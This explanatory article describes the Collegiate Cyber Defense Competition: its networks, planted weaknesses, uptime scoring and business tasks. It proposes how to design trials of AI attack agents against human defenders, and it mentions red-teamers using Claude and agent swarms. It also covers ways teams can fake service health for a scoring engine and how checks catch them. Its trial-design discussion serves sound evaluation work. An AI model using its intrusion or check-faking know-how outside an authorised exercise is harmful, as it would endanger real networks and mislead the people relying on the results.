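# The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition: how its networks, uptime scoring and business tasks work, and what they offer trials of AI attackers against human defenders

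## The competition and the people who run it

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) is a yearly contest for college students in the United States. Teams of up to eight take over the computer network of an invented company and run it while professional hackers try to break in. Every team at an event starts with the same network, with weaknesses the organisers left on purpose. The students have to keep web, mail and other services working, answer requests from people who play their managers and customers, and find and remove intruders, often all at once. The Center for Infrastructure Assurance and Security (CIAS) at the University of Texas at San Antonio ran the first competition and still hosts the national final. More than 200 colleges and universities entered the 2025 season, according to CIAS's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025).

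### Origins

The idea came out of a meeting in San Antonio on 27 and 28 February 2004, where educators, students, officials and people from industry discussed whether colleges needed a regular cyber security exercise with a common structure. NCCDC's *Our History* describes the meeting; NCCDC, short for National CCDC, is the name of both the final and the organisation behind the season. The group wanted a format that any institution could copy and that a small school could enter on equal terms with a large one. According to *Past Winners*, an older NCCDC page, participants also worried that better hardware or bandwidth might favour some teams, and that the contest would need clear rules and impartial scoring. The identical networks partly address the first worry.

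CIAS hosted the first event, for the Southwestern region, in April 2005, according to the official date, though the abstract of an early conference paper, *The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition*, gives March. CIAS counts five schools and 40 students in that first year, and 241 schools and 2,880 students in 2019. A federal grant that ran from 2012 to 2017 supported the competition by paying for regional hosts, a common set of rules and shared scoring systems, according to *Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Effort* (2018), a University of Texas at San Antonio report to the Air Force Research Laboratory by Dwayne Williams, the competition's director. Regional events still follow one national rulebook, with local additions.

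CCDC's founders chose to have students take over a network that somebody else built and that a company supposedly depends on. In other student exercises, a group spent a semester designing, configuring and protecting its own network. CCDC students do not know where their network's weak points are, they cannot take it down for a week to clean it, and any repair may break something that users need. For example, Clay Molitor, who captained Western Washington University's 2026 team, explains in the university's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026) that his team had to secure Active Directory, the Microsoft software that manages a company's users and services, without breaking it.

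Most other hacking contests set different tasks. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players solve separate puzzles, each of which yields a hidden piece of text, the flag, that earns points. Crimson Defense's 12-hour CTF for college students in September 2025 included puzzles in cryptography, password cracking and reverse engineering. In the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition, students take the attacking side, doing the work of a firm that clients hire to test their security. The Southwest regional's *What is CCDC?* says of CCDC, "There's no flag to find." A CTF puzzle stays solved, but a mail server that works at ten o'clock may be down by eleven because an attacker stopped it or a student blocked the wrong port, so CCDC officials have to keep measuring throughout the event.

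### Teams and the season

NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025) limits each school to one team, which picks its eight players from a roster of at most twelve. All must be full-time students at the school they represent, with a narrow exception for those in their last semester, and no more than two may be graduate students. A staff member coaches the team beforehand but may not help once the event begins, even overnight.

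Players may bring books and printed checklists, but not phones, laptops or storage drives unless officials have agreed in advance. On the internet, they may use only free resources that every other team could also reach. Scripts that the students wrote themselves must have been public for at least three months, and the team must declare them to the officials, who pass the links to the other teams. A script may not send its work to a cloud service outside the competition. According to NCCDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these limits are meant to give every team the same tools and conditions.

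The season runs from January to April. NCCDC's *Registration* lists nine regions for 2026: At Large, Mid-Atlantic, Midwest, Northeast, Pacific Rim, Rocky Mountain, Southeast, Southwest and Western. At Large, which holds its events online, began as a region for schools in places such as Alaska and Hawaii, from which travel to a regional cost too much. Each region held at least one qualifier between 17 January and 21 February and a regional between 28 February and 29 March.

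In the qualifiers, teams earn points for solving challenges, removing malware and correcting faulty settings. Only the regionals and the final have the full mixture of services, business tasks and live attackers. Eight teams reached the 2026 Rocky Mountain regional, according to its host, Regis University, and only the winner was sure of a place in the final.

Ten teams play in the national final. Nine are regional winners, and the tenth qualifies through a wildcard event, where the runner-up of the Northeast regional, for example, gets a second chance. The 2026 final took place online on 24 and 25 April. Dakota State University won, ahead of the University of Virginia and Western Washington (Dakota State University, *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title*, 2026).

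### Who does what

Everyone at an event belongs to a team with a colour. The national rules define six.

- The blue team is the group of students defending a network. Its captain speaks for it to the officials.
- The red team consists of security professionals who attack the blue teams' networks. They try to get in, then to steal sensitive data, then to disrupt the company's work, and they may delete files and stop services to do it.
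- The black team, which the rules also call Operations, builds the network and keeps the competition running. It is where students turn when a server is beyond their own repair.
- The white team watches the students in their rooms, enforces the rules and evaluates performance.
- Volunteers on the orange team play the company's customers and employees.
- The gold team handles support and communication.

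Regions adapt the scheme. In the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), the handbook for students at that region's final round, the gold team is the director and the people who handle logistics and sponsors. The black team there also sets up the scoring engine, the software that regularly tests whether each service works, and helps the white team write the technical injects. Injects are business tasks with deadlines, sent to every team during play.

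Volunteers fill many of these jobs. Nightwing, the main sponsor of the 2025 final, sent more than 20 people, some to act as employees or customers and others to attack. That is a lot of skilled labour for ten student teams, and anyone who copies the format should plan for it.

Several rules keep the roles apart. Coaches may not join any of the staff teams. Students may talk to the red team at meals and receptions but may not contact it during play, and a blue team that attacks anything outside its own network is disqualified immediately. When a team plays from its own campus, an on-site judge must be present throughout. That judge may sit on an advisory board at the school but may have no other tie to it. In the Northeast, the chief judge, who makes the final decisions on scoring, may have no past or present connection with any school in the league.

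### One event, from login to debrief

The 2026 Northeast regional, at Middlesex Community College, ran from Friday 20 March to Sunday 22 March. Its handbook describes how the time is spent.

On Friday the students checked in between 8:00 and 9:00, showed their student cards and attended an opening ceremony. They went to their rooms at 9:30, and play began at 10:00. In the scenario, they had just joined ChefOps, a company that runs computer systems for restaurants and other food businesses, and were responsible for its network and its clients' networks.

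Teams start by logging in with a network connection, usernames and passwords that staff provide, and they lose no points for asking about any of these. What they do next depends on how they have prepared. Derya Yavuz Ionescu, who captained the University of Texas at San Antonio team in 2026, says in the university's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) that each of her players had a list of actions to carry out as soon as they touched a keyboard.

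From then on, the scoring engine tests the services at a fixed interval. Injects arrive through Google Classroom, written as messages from a manager, work orders or repair tickets, and late answers earn no points. Officials also check at random times whether one of the company's employees can still log in to one of its systems, so a team loses points if it locks everyone out to stop the hackers. Meanwhile, the students look for signs of intrusion and write an incident report on each intrusion they find. If they cannot fix a machine, they open a ticket with the black team and usually lose points for the help.

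At the Pacific Rim regional the same weekend, eight Western Washington students had 13 computers to defend. Their injects included a network diagram, a password policy and a poem about good security habits. To distract them, the organisers had actors playing customers phone for help with killing a spider or removing Russian hackers from their walls. At the national final in April, the San Antonio team lost its main identity systems, which control who may log in, and had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept coming.

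Play in the Northeast stopped at 16:00 on Friday. Only officials may enter the rooms overnight. The teams played again on Saturday from 9:30 to 14:30, for a scheduled total of 11 hours over the two days, with a 45-minute lunch period each day. The final is longer, with eight or more hours of competition a day, according to CIAS. Students see no running score during play, although officials may publish the rankings at the start of each day.

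On Sunday, the red, black and white teams were scheduled to give debriefs from 10:45 to 11:30, followed by the awards. Although short, the debriefs are probably important to the students because they can compare what they noticed with what the attackers did.

### The scoring rule

Section 9 of the national rules sets out how scoring works, and the regions set the point values. Teams gain points by keeping the required services working and by completing injects, and the organisers put each at roughly half of what a team can earn. Teams lose points for service-level violations (leaving a service down too long), for recovery help such as having staff rebuild a server, and for successful intrusions by the red team. A thorough incident report that correctly identifies a successful attack and deals with it may reduce the penalty, but a vague one does not. If a team's own firewall rule blocks the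 scoring engine, the team bears the loss. Officials may disqualify a team if someone alters a system so that the engine records a dead service as working.

These rules are dated 10 December 2025 and cover the 2026 season. NCCDC does not appear to have issued a 2027 edition yet. The next edition could also come in December, shortly before the qualifiers, so a designer who borrows a rule should check its wording then.

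### A testing ground

People have used the competition to test new technology before. From 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security placed products from its research programme in the national final, reasoning that the event came close to the conditions of a working company without putting a real one at risk. Engineers from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory brought a program that displays network traffic visually, and the volume of traffic at the final exposed performance faults they had not been able to trigger elsewhere. A year later the organisers gave the ten finalists an identity-card system to install, and only one team got every part of it to work. Both results helped the developers, and neither depended on who was attacking.

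Replacing the attackers is a larger change. CCDC can rank its student teams because they all face the same network and much the same red team, so a difference in score is some evidence of how well they defended. The scores were not designed to measure how capable the attackers were. The red team is also there to teach. Andy Green, a lecturer at Kennesaw State University, which has been involved since 2006, said that the most important quality in a red team is an educational mindset (Kennesaw State University, 2017).

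The competition was built to test student defenders against human attackers, but it has already been used with an AI agent, meaning here an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of an intrusion itself. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) describes how an AI attack tool was taken to the 2026 Western regional, where it faced student teams and a defence made up entirely of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Which parts of the competition still measure something useful when the attacker is an AI agent?

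## Building the network that defenders inherit

The scoring, the business tasks and the attacks all run on a network that the black team designs, builds and copies before any student logs in. The students inherit its faults, which the red team looks for. If the network is too weak or the attacker has seen it before, the result will not mean much, even with careful scoring.

### The company and its machines

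The black team begins by inventing a company, which changes from season to season. In 2025, Northeast students worked for PlaceboPharma, according to the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League (NECCDL) in its *NECCDC 2025 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2025). In 2026 they worked for ChefOps, which by the January qualifier had signed a contract with Ocean Crest Kitchens, a regional restaurant chain that was replacing its old systems, according to NECCDL's *2026 Season Qualifier Blue Team Packet* (2026). By the March regional, the staff had upgraded the chain's networks and joined them to ChefOps's own.

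This story gives the black team a reason to run old and new machines side by side. The old ones have weaknesses that their makers fixed long ago in later versions, and the new ones run software that few students have managed before. For the qualifier, NECCDL named 21 technologies that might appear and confirmed nine: Windows Server, Active Directory, two families of Linux, WordPress, the pfSense firewall, Teleport, Grafana and Falco. Teleport controls remote logins, Grafana charts how systems are running, and Falco raises an alarm when a Linux machine behaves oddly.

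The black team then connects the machines so that they depend on one another. A web shop needs its database, and nearly everything needs name lookup, which turns a machine's name into an address. Iowa State University's International Cyber Defense Competition, a separate contest with a similar format, specifies some of these links in its scenario document for a fictional city's transport system. The ticketing machine must be able to request security certificates from another server, and administrators must be able to log in to that server remotely with full rights (ICDC 2026). A student who closes the remote login to keep hackers out therefore breaks a required function.

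The Western region builds larger networks. *WRCCDC Regionals Writeup* (2025), by the student competitor moonpiedumplings, describes three linked networks at the 2025 regional, one in a cloud system and another cut off from the internet. The staff counted about 300 physical systems and 200 virtual machines at the event, and the student's team counted about 39 machines of its own. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026), by the red-team member Qweary, reports that the black team nearly doubled the number of scored services for 2026 compared with earlier practice events. Each team had office machines, wireless routers, a cloud environment, cameras and thermal printers. On the second day the organisers added an industrial control panel, with lights and sirens, that represented a hydroelectric plant.

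### Planting weaknesses and copying the network

Black teams plant weaknesses in the operating system by leaving default passwords, skipping updates or installing malware. They also leave faults in the applications' code, so that a web form, for example, runs whatever a visitor types as a command. A student who moves an application to a clean machine leaves the operating system's weaknesses behind but brings the faults in the code along.

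At the 2025 Western regional, a student who goes by moonpiedumplings looked after a laptop that already had malware on it. The student found a program that gave an outsider remote control, told the judges in a presentation that it was not running, and later discovered that it was. The student also found a scheduled job but could not tell whether the black team had planted it or the red team had added it during play. That uncertainty hardly matters in a student contest, but in a trial of an AI attacker, designers would not know whether to credit the agent with the job. They therefore need a complete list of what they planted and a saved copy of every machine from before the start.

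The same laptop ran a scored service in which users could write and run Python programs. Anyone who reached the service could run code with full control of the machine, and the team could not switch it off without failing its service checks. Designers who want a weakness to last through an event can build it into a service like this. They can also use the rules. In *International CDC Feb 2026* (2026), a member of Drake University's team describes a known weakness that the rules of Iowa State's 2026 event required defenders to leave open, so they could only watch for intruders who used it and respond.

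Once the network works, the black team copies it for each competing team. The Northeast's eight black-team volunteers described their 2026 network in Terraform and Ansible, tools that create and configure servers from text files, so they could build the same machines for all ten teams. In 2025, Western staff cut the time to deploy one team's copy from two hours to 30 minutes.

Identical copies make the students' scores comparable, but they also help the attackers. A password or backdoor that works on one network at the start probably works on all of them. At the 2026 Western regional, one red-team member wrote a script that set off the lights and sirens on every team's control panel at once, except where students had unplugged the panel. An AI attack agent could also benefit by using what it learned on one copy against the next. Trial designers who want to count ten networks as ten separate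 results should clear the agent's memory and notes between networks.

Competition networks also have faults that nobody planned. Students in the 2026 Northeast regional opened 88 requests for help, 50 of them about infrastructure, according to NECCDL's *Regional Awards Ceremony* (2026). At the 2025 Western regional, teams won back many points because of staff errors. At that year's national final, a major outage halfway through the second day forced staff to reset the environment, according to *CCDC*, an essay by Magill, a former captain of the University of Central Florida team. Competition organisers can refund points, but in a trial an accidental outage can look like a successful attack. The designers should therefore run the whole network under scoring for at least a day with no attacker present, and repair or record whatever fails.

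### The opening minutes

When play begins, students often have little more than a short list of addresses or possible services. They scan the network to see which machines respond, write down what each one does, and change passwords. In its 2025 debrief, the Western staff advised teams to record how the machines connect as well as which machines they have. Otherwise a student can shut down a device that looks unimportant and lose services elsewhere. One team that year lost its scoring after shutting down a device it needed.

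Every system in the Northeast competition also has a staff account that the black team uses for scoring and repairs, and student teams may not remove or restrict it (NECCDL, *Regional Info Session #1*, 2026). This rule is difficult for students who have been told to distrust every account on the machine.

The number of people and workstations limits how fast a team can do all this. Northeast teams had eight laptops each in 2026. moonpiedumplings's team began with three usable workstations for its 39 or so machines and later raised that to five.

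The red team starts at the same time and usually tries the easiest attacks first. Western attackers said in the 2025 debrief that they had prepared nothing exotic and had searched for what was open and vulnerable, which is often enough. ISUCDC's *Red Team Debrief* (2026), from the group that runs Iowa State's contests, reports that five of 11 teams at a 2026 high school event still had default passwords. College students should do better, but the Northeast staff still included "Change your default passwords!" in their advice after the 2026 regional.

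The fastest intrusion described from the 2026 season happened at the national final. In his own account, *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, published two days after the event, red-team member Qweary (2026) writes that he had full control of the opposing blue team's Windows domain, the group of machines and accounts that Active Directory manages, within 15 minutes of the start. He had spent the days before the event preparing plans and scripts, and he worked with Swarnam, his set of AI agents, but he does not say what he did and what the agents did in those 15 minutes.

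Even if the time is exactly right, it is weak evidence of the man's skill or the agents', because he used a published weakness and any competent attacker who tried it that early might have got the same result. The students' later defense is more informative. They repeatedly broke the access he had gained on the first day and restored their name lookup several times after the attackers took it down. They lost it for good only near the end, and they finished sixth of ten. A trial that ended at the first full compromise would have recorded only that the students lost in a quarter of an hour.

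### Replacement systems and prepared scripts

Some teams try to avoid repairing the systems they inherit by building a clean web server or a complete virtual machine at home and swapping it in as soon as play begins. Other teams bring a hardening script, a program that changes settings in bulk to make a machine harder to attack, and run it everywhere before looking at anything. The script may change every password, close unfamiliar ports and disable services that seem unnecessary.

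Companies also rebuild servers from templates and apply standard security settings automatically, with good reason, but their engineers normally know what a server is for before they replace it. In the competition, replacing a server in the first minute removes many of the planted weaknesses, along with the need to work out what is on the network.

NCCDC's 2026 rules bar teams from moving a scored service to another system or putting it in a container (a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs) unless an inject or the local rules allow it. Scripts must have been public for three months on a site with no university connection, such as GitHub. Once students have declared a script, they may not change it without officials' permission, and officials may reject the script outright. The rules also ban scripts that deliberately break normal functions, for example by cutting every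 outgoing connection after 30 seconds.

The freeze still let Northeast teams update their submitted scripts until 13 March, a week before the regional. The red team also reads the published scripts, a drawback the rule's drafters may not have considered. The University of Central Florida's students spent two years on Red Baron, a program of about 30,000 lines that watches machines for signs of intrusion. According to Magill, the red teams at both the regional and the national final prepared ways to defeat it, and looked for it to identify his team.

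Rules need referees, and a black team can also build the network so that shortcuts cost points without anyone having to catch them:

- It can make service-level violations more expensive in the first hours, when a hasty swap or script is most likely to cause an outage. Honest students also break things while exploring, so the increase should be modest.
- It can link the services. If a replacement mail server does not recognise the accounts in Active Directory, mail fails and so does anything that sends mail.
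- It can leave evidence on the original machines, such as odd log entries or old malware, and later send an inject that asks what happened there. A team that has wiped the machine cannot answer.
- It can ask early on for an inventory of the network as the team found it, including software versions and connections between machines.

Charging points for staff help discourages another shortcut, wiping a server whenever it looks infected. In the Northeast in 2026, a team had a budget of 1,000 points for such help. A clean copy of a server used 30 points, multiplied by 1 for the first charged request, 1 for the second, then 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, so seven clean copies would use 990 points. Each copy also restores every planted weakness and erases the team's repairs.

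A trial with an AI attacker should keep the ban on replacements, although real defenders would be free to make them. If the defenders swap out half the machines, the designers no longer know which weaknesses the agent faced, and an attack might fail only because there was nothing left to find. The case for banning hardening scripts is less clear because working defenders use them, so it is probably better to approve a fixed set before the trial and give it to every team.

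### Choices for an AI attacker

Organisers of student competitions want every team to face an intruder, so a network that is easy to break into suits them. A trial that compares AI attackers needs a network with some weaknesses that almost any attacker can use and others that only a strong one will find. Suppose one agent can use only published weaknesses in common products, and another can also find new faults in unfamiliar code. If a single published weakness gives control of the domain, both succeed within minutes and get the same score. They also get the same score if neither can get in, and in both cases the scores don't show which agent is stronger.

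An agent may have information about the network from its training data or from a web search during the trial. Childers, Boe and colleagues (2010) observed that organisers can seldom reuse a competition, because people publish the weaknesses and solutions afterwards. CCDC networks also become public. The Northeast staff promised to put the code for their 2026 network on GitHub, and one student captain describes rebuilding a competition network for practice (4rji, *Cyber Defense Team Captain Journey*). This material helps students, but trial designers cannot assume that an agent has never seen a published network.

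The arrangement of the network and its custom applications should be new. The individual products can be familiar, since real companies run Windows Server and WordPress and real attackers know both. Custom applications do not always take long to build. The 2025 Western staff ran eight and wrote one of them, a satellite control system, in four hours. The designers should keep the build code private until the last trial is over. Before the trials begin, they can ask the model about the invented company and its machines. A correct answer would be a clear warning that the model had seen the material, although a wrong one would not prove that it hadn't.

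The Northeast qualifier gave defenders almost no head start. Students received their passwords at 10:00, when scoring began. A week earlier, however, they could explore part of the environment for two hours, unscored. The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives students much more time in its CyberForce competition. They received their 2025 scenario on 27 October, ahead of the event, according to DOE's *2025 CyberForce Competition Expectations* (2025), and Magill says that teams get their environment weeks in advance.

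The Southeast region, by contrast, lets the red team plant access before the students start. At the 2026 national final, the organisers gave the red team access to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Magill objects that the red team had no such access at previous finals and that nobody had told the competing teams about the change.

With no head start, a trial mostly measures who surveys an unfamiliar network faster, which favours software. Magill recalls his team struggling to keep up at the 2026 final as the red team used Claude to test all of the team's web applications at once. Defenders of a real company would already know their systems, so giving defenders no head start in a trial probably makes the attacker look more dangerous than it is. A head start of several weeks would let good defenders fix nearly every weakness. A few hours is a sensible default, and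 running some teams with no head start would show how much those hours help. Planted access tests whether defenders can find and remove an agent that is already inside, so designers should not mix those results with results from trials in which the agent has to break in.

**Whether to include physical equipment.** Physical devices such as cameras, printers and control panels let defenders pull a plug and let attackers use radio. At the 2026 Western regional, a red-team member with several antennas broke into every blue team's router. An AI agent that works through a network connection can't do anything comparable, and the organisers excused the AI-run defence from some of the devices for a similar reason. Unless a trial is about industrial or wireless systems, physical equipment adds cost and makes the two sides harder to compare. Designers can simulate it instead, as the 2026 national final,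 held online, did with a water-treatment plant. Several AI agents refused to touch the simulated plant, so it would be wise to check for refusals before a trial, to avoid mistaking one for a successful defence.

### Grading the weaknesses: a worked example

Suppose a designer plants 12 weaknesses in a copy of the network and asks five experienced testers to attack it for four hours with nobody defending it. The designer then grades each weakness by how many testers exploited it. These numbers are only illustrative.

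| Grade | Result in the pilot | Example | What defenders must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least four of five testers use it within 30 minutes | A default password on a kiosk | Change the password |
| Medium | At least two testers use it within four hours | A login key left on a file server that opens a second machine | Find the key, replace it and check where it worked |
| Hard | One tester or none uses it, and the designer has shown that it works | A fault in a custom application | Find the fault in the code and repair it without stopping the service |

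If the designer keeps four easy, four medium and four hard weaknesses, agent A might use four easy, three medium and one hard, for a total of eight, while agent B uses four easy and one medium, for a total of five. On a network with 12 easy weaknesses, both would probably have scored 12. Agent A's one hard weakness may have been luck, so the designer would want several runs before calling A better at finding new faults.

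This only works if the easy weaknesses lead nowhere important. If the kiosk's password also gives control of the domain, the agent controls every Windows machine after one step and has no reason to look for the other 11 weaknesses. The kiosk therefore needs an account that works nowhere else. The designer should also check in the pilot that no tester took control of the domain through easy weaknesses alone.

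A weakness can also be hard for one side and easy for the other. At the 2025 Western regional, one web application had a planted fault that let typed text run as commands, and no blue team found it during the event. The red team knew about it, and exploiting such a fault takes far less work than finding it. The insecure Python service at the same event was easy for both sides to find but almost impossible for the defenders to secure while keeping it in use. Each weakness is worth grading separately for attack and defence, with a note of whether the attacker will be told anything about it beforehand.

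The head start also changes the mixture of weaknesses. With an hour to prepare, competent defenders should close most of the easy ones before the agent arrives, so a network that looked balanced in the pilot becomes mainly a test of the medium and hard ones. The designer can allow for this by having a practice team work on a copy of the network for the planned head start, then counting the weaknesses that are still open.

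## Scoring whether services stay up

A team can block outside attacks on every weakness in its network, planted or not, by unplugging the cable that connects it to the outside. Unplugging also protected control panels from the siren script at the 2026 Western regional. If a trial counted only intrusions, the defenders' best strategy would be to disconnect everything in the first minute. The AI agent would fail to break in, and the designers might conclude that it was harmless, even though the company could no longer do business.

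Many ordinary defences are milder versions of the same thing. Blocking foreign addresses, deleting old accounts and switching off file uploads each remove a way in for attackers, but each may also remove something that customers or staff use. The competition makes students weigh security against that loss by awarding about half of the available points for services that work. A trial with live defenders needs some equivalent, because otherwise they could ignore the loss, which no real company can do.

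### What a service check does

The scoring engine simulates the company's customers and employees. For each scored service, it stores the address to contact, the request to send, the answer to expect and, for some services, a username and password. It periodically checks every team's services and records a pass or fail for each.

The National CyberWatch Center's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Qualifier Team Packet* (2025) describes the checks for a seven-hour online event in which each team had ten virtual machines:

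- For a web server, the engine requests a particular page, saves the result to a file and compares it with the expected page. It does the same over an encrypted connection.
- For mail, it sends and receives a message through a valid account, as an employee away from the office would. It also connects to the mailbox service with usernames from Active Directory, runs a series of commands and examines the output.
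- For name lookup, it requests the addresses that belong to certain names, and each request that the server answers earns points.

That event's list had no check for remote login, which lets people run commands on a machine from a distance. Where organisers do score it, the engine usually logs in with an ordinary account. Stronger checks also run a command and compare its output with the expected result.

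The web check compares the whole page, so it fails if an attacker replaces the home page, even though the server still answers. A failed check reveals little about its cause. The web server may have crashed, an attacker may have stopped its database or a student may have mistyped a setting. Researchers running a trial have to determine the cause before they credit the attacker.

A service's score can also depend on whether the engine looks for it by name or by numerical address. An engine that uses the address will pass a web shop that customers cannot find because name lookup is down.

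At Iowa State University's contests, the engine checks every service every five minutes, according to the *Competition Scoring Guide* from ISEAGE, the university's security test network. The Northeast also uses an interval that staff set beforehand, while the Mid-Atlantic engine checks at random intervals. With a five-minute interval, a two-minute outage has a 40% chance of overlapping a check, so students can restart a server without much risk. The engine will also miss many short interruptions caused by an attacker.

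In the Mid-Atlantic event, a web portal shows students which of their services are passing, so a student who breaks the mail server while repairing it can find out fairly soon.

Password changes are a common reason for failed checks. Students change passwords in the first minutes, but the scoring engine still has the old ones. In many competitions, the checks that use those accounts fail until the team enters the new passwords on the scoring website. An attacker who changes a user's password causes the same failure, and the team then has to notice, reset the password and report the new one.

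The National CyberWatch Center saves students some of this work by never scoring through administrator accounts. Students can change the passwords for those accounts, which attackers want most, without telling anybody. Trial designers could do the same. They should also keep the scoring engine out of the AI attacker's reach, since it holds working passwords for accounts on every team's network.

### How passes become points

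Under the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's 2026 rules, each passed check adds points, with more for services that matter more to the company. A failed check neither adds nor subtracts points. The same rule appears in the league's *NECCDC 2024 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2024) and on its general scoring page.

The 2026 Northeast regional had 11 scheduled hours of play. If its engine checked each service every five minutes, as Iowa State's does, it would have made 12 checks an hour, or 132 per service over the event. A service that was down for an hour would have failed 12 checks and lost 9.1% of its points. If scoring stopped for the two 45-minute lunches, there would have been 114 checks per service, and the same outage would have lost it 10.5%.

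If ten services are weighted equally, a team would lose only 0.9% of all service points when one is down for an hour. It could lose 9.1% if that service is name lookup and the other nine depend on it, so a sensible team repairs name lookup first.

In a service-level agreement, a company promises its customers a minimum level of service, and it often has to pay compensation if it falls short. The national rules similarly take points for service-level violations, but they don't say how many. Students in the Northeast in 2026 weren't given a figure either. Disconnecting or disabling a network service there counted as unauthorised and "might incur" a violation, depending on how severe it was and how critical the service was.

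In 2015 the same regional's organisers told students that the penalty for physically disconnecting or switching off network equipment would be roughly the same as for four hours of downtime (NECCDC, 2015). The rule also applied to unplugging individual servers, and teams needed approval before they restarted network equipment.

Organisers can also have software calculate the penalty. The open-source program Scoring Engine can do this, though the feature is off by default. According to its *SLA Penalties & Dynamic Scoring* page, the default settings take 10% of a service's earned points after about five failed checks in a row, then another 10% for each further failure, up to 50%. The page's explanation and worked examples disagree about whether the first deduction comes at the fifth or sixth failure, so organisers should test the feature before using it. Competitions may also choose other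 values.

The table applies each rule to a one-hour outage in an 11-hour event with five-minute checks, with one point for each pass.

| Rule | Points lost to missed checks | Further deduction | Points left out of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast 2026, failed checks only | 12 | None | 120 (90.9%) |
| Scoring Engine defaults, switched on | 12 | 60, half of what the service earned | 60 (45.5%) |
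| Northeast 2015, if the team itself unplugged the network | 12 | About 48, for four hours of downtime | 72 (54.5%) |

The second row assumes that the deduction stays after the service recovers.

The difference matters most to a team considering disconnecting. Under the 2026 rule, a team that took its whole network offline for the last hour would lose 9.1% of the service points, or about 4.5% of all the points on offer. A team can lose up to half of all points to successful attacks, so one that expects to lose more than 4.5% to intruders in that hour would gain by disconnecting, unless officials charged it with a violation. Under the 2015 rule, the same hour offline would count as much as five hours of downtime, and the team would lose 45.5% of the service points, so few teams would risk it.

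Steep automatic penalties also distort the score. With the Scoring Engine defaults, a service loses 70.5 of its 132 points in one 45-minute outage. It loses only 20 points in five separate 20-minute outages, although it is down for more than twice as long, because no run of failures is long enough to trigger a penalty. An attacker who knows the rule would aim for one long outage, and defenders would briefly restore a service just to break a run of failures.

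In a trial, penalties help discourage defenders from disconnecting, but they are a poor measure of the attacker. Designers should keep every raw check result and report plain uptime, the share of checks passed, alongside any score that includes penalties.

Scoring Engine can also change the value of a check during the event. If an organiser switches this on, the default settings double the points for the first ten rounds of checks and halve them from round 50, which comes just over four hours in if rounds are five minutes apart. Doubling early points discourages hasty changes, but halving later ones also halves the points a team loses by disconnecting at the end, when a tired team is likely to consider it.

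### When a defence blocks the scorer

NCCDC lets students use automatic countermeasures, such as cutting suspicious connections. If a countermeasure or firewall rule interferes with the scoring engine or manual checks by staff, the team alone is responsible.

Teams can easily block the scoring engine by mistake. It contacts every service repeatedly, possibly always from the same address, as a simple attack tool would. For example, a student might change a mail user's password and forget to report it. The engine then tries the old password every five minutes, and after several failures a security tool bans its address. The web and name-lookup checks now fail too, and the team stops earning points until somebody finds the ban, even though all its services work.

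The rule is strict, but without it officials would have to decide whether the team had a good reason for each blocked check. It is also fair in most cases, because a firewall that blocks the scoring engine would probably block some customers too. The Mid-Atlantic organisers warn students that automatic programs may send both normal and suspicious traffic from random addresses, so students cannot treat all unfamiliar traffic as an attack.

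Designers of an AI trial should keep the rule, tell the defenders about it in advance, and decide what to do if the agent exploits it. For example, an agent that shares a range of addresses with ordinary customers could send obvious attacks until the defenders block the whole range. Real attackers could do the same, which is a good reason to count the outage in the agent's favour.

### Making a broken service look healthy

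Passing the scoring engine's checks is often easier than running the service they test. Officials may disqualify a student who misleads the engine, penalise the team or do both, but only if they notice, which depends mostly on how they built the checks.

The subtlest method is to respond properly only to the scoring engine and block everyone else. A team identifies the engine's requests by their addresses, timing or reported browser name. On some web pages, the team can also add an image that loads from a server it controls elsewhere, and that server records where each visitor really comes from.

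Organisers can prevent most of this by sending checks from many addresses, mixed among those of the red team and ordinary users. They can also vary the browser name and the order of requests, and set the engine not to load anything from outside the competition. Mixing addresses requires staff to coordinate the engine with the red team. It also stops defenders from blocking the attacker by address, which seems reasonable, since real attackers can use many addresses. Mixing is close to essential in an AI trial, because if the agent always came from one address that nobody else used, defenders could end the trial with a single firewall rule.

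Other teams replace the service with a stub, a small program that gives the expected replies and does nothing else. A mail stub greets the engine and accepts its message, then discards it. A deeper check exposes the stub by sending a message that contains a random number, then retrieving that message from the recipient's mailbox. Deeper checks are harder to write, and they fail more often for reasons unrelated to either side.

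A team can stub a website with a static copy, by saving the pages of the company's web shop and serving the saved files in place of the application. The pages look right, but nobody can log in, search or buy anything. A check that only compares one page with the expected version, as the Mid-Atlantic web check does, would probably pass the copy. To catch it, the engine can log in, place an order and later look for the order on a different page.

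The last method is to run a service only at check time. If checks arrive exactly every five minutes, a script can start the web server ten seconds before each one and stop it ten seconds after. The service then has 100% recorded uptime but runs less than 7% of the time. Random intervals defeat the script, and a range of two to eight minutes, for example, would keep the average at five. Every team should get the same random schedule so that none is luckier than another.

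Staff at Iowa State's contests can stop a fake service from earning points by marking it as administratively down, and from then on its checks fail whatever state it is in, according to ISEAGE. ISEAGE's *Competition Rules* also require each server to meet the scenario's access and functional requirements before it earns any points from the automatic scanner.

### Defences that stop people working

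Some teams, without meaning to cheat, remove whatever an attacker might use, including things the company needs. The automatic checks keep passing because none of them tests those things.

| Defence | What stops working | A check that would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off scheduled tasks, where intruders often hide programs | Backups, log clean-up and the renewal of security certificates | Request a backup late in the event |
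| Blocking all outgoing traffic | Software updates, clock synchronisation and outgoing mail | Fetch an update and send mail to an outside address |
| Removing name lookup from a server's settings | Any program that finds another machine by name | Use a function that needs a second server |
| Accepting a user's password but giving no command line | Administrators' daily work | Log in, run a command and read the output |
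| Ending every connection after a few seconds | Large file transfers and long work sessions | Transfer a large file |

NCCDC's 2026 rules ban prepared scripts that set every Linux user's shell, the program that accepts commands, to one that closes immediately. A login check that tested only the password might still pass after such a script had run.

Many restrictions are good practice, such as turning off the printing service on a server that never prints or refusing outdated forms of encryption. The check should still pass after such a change if a competent administrator would do the same at a real company and everyone there could still do their jobs.

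### What makes a check good

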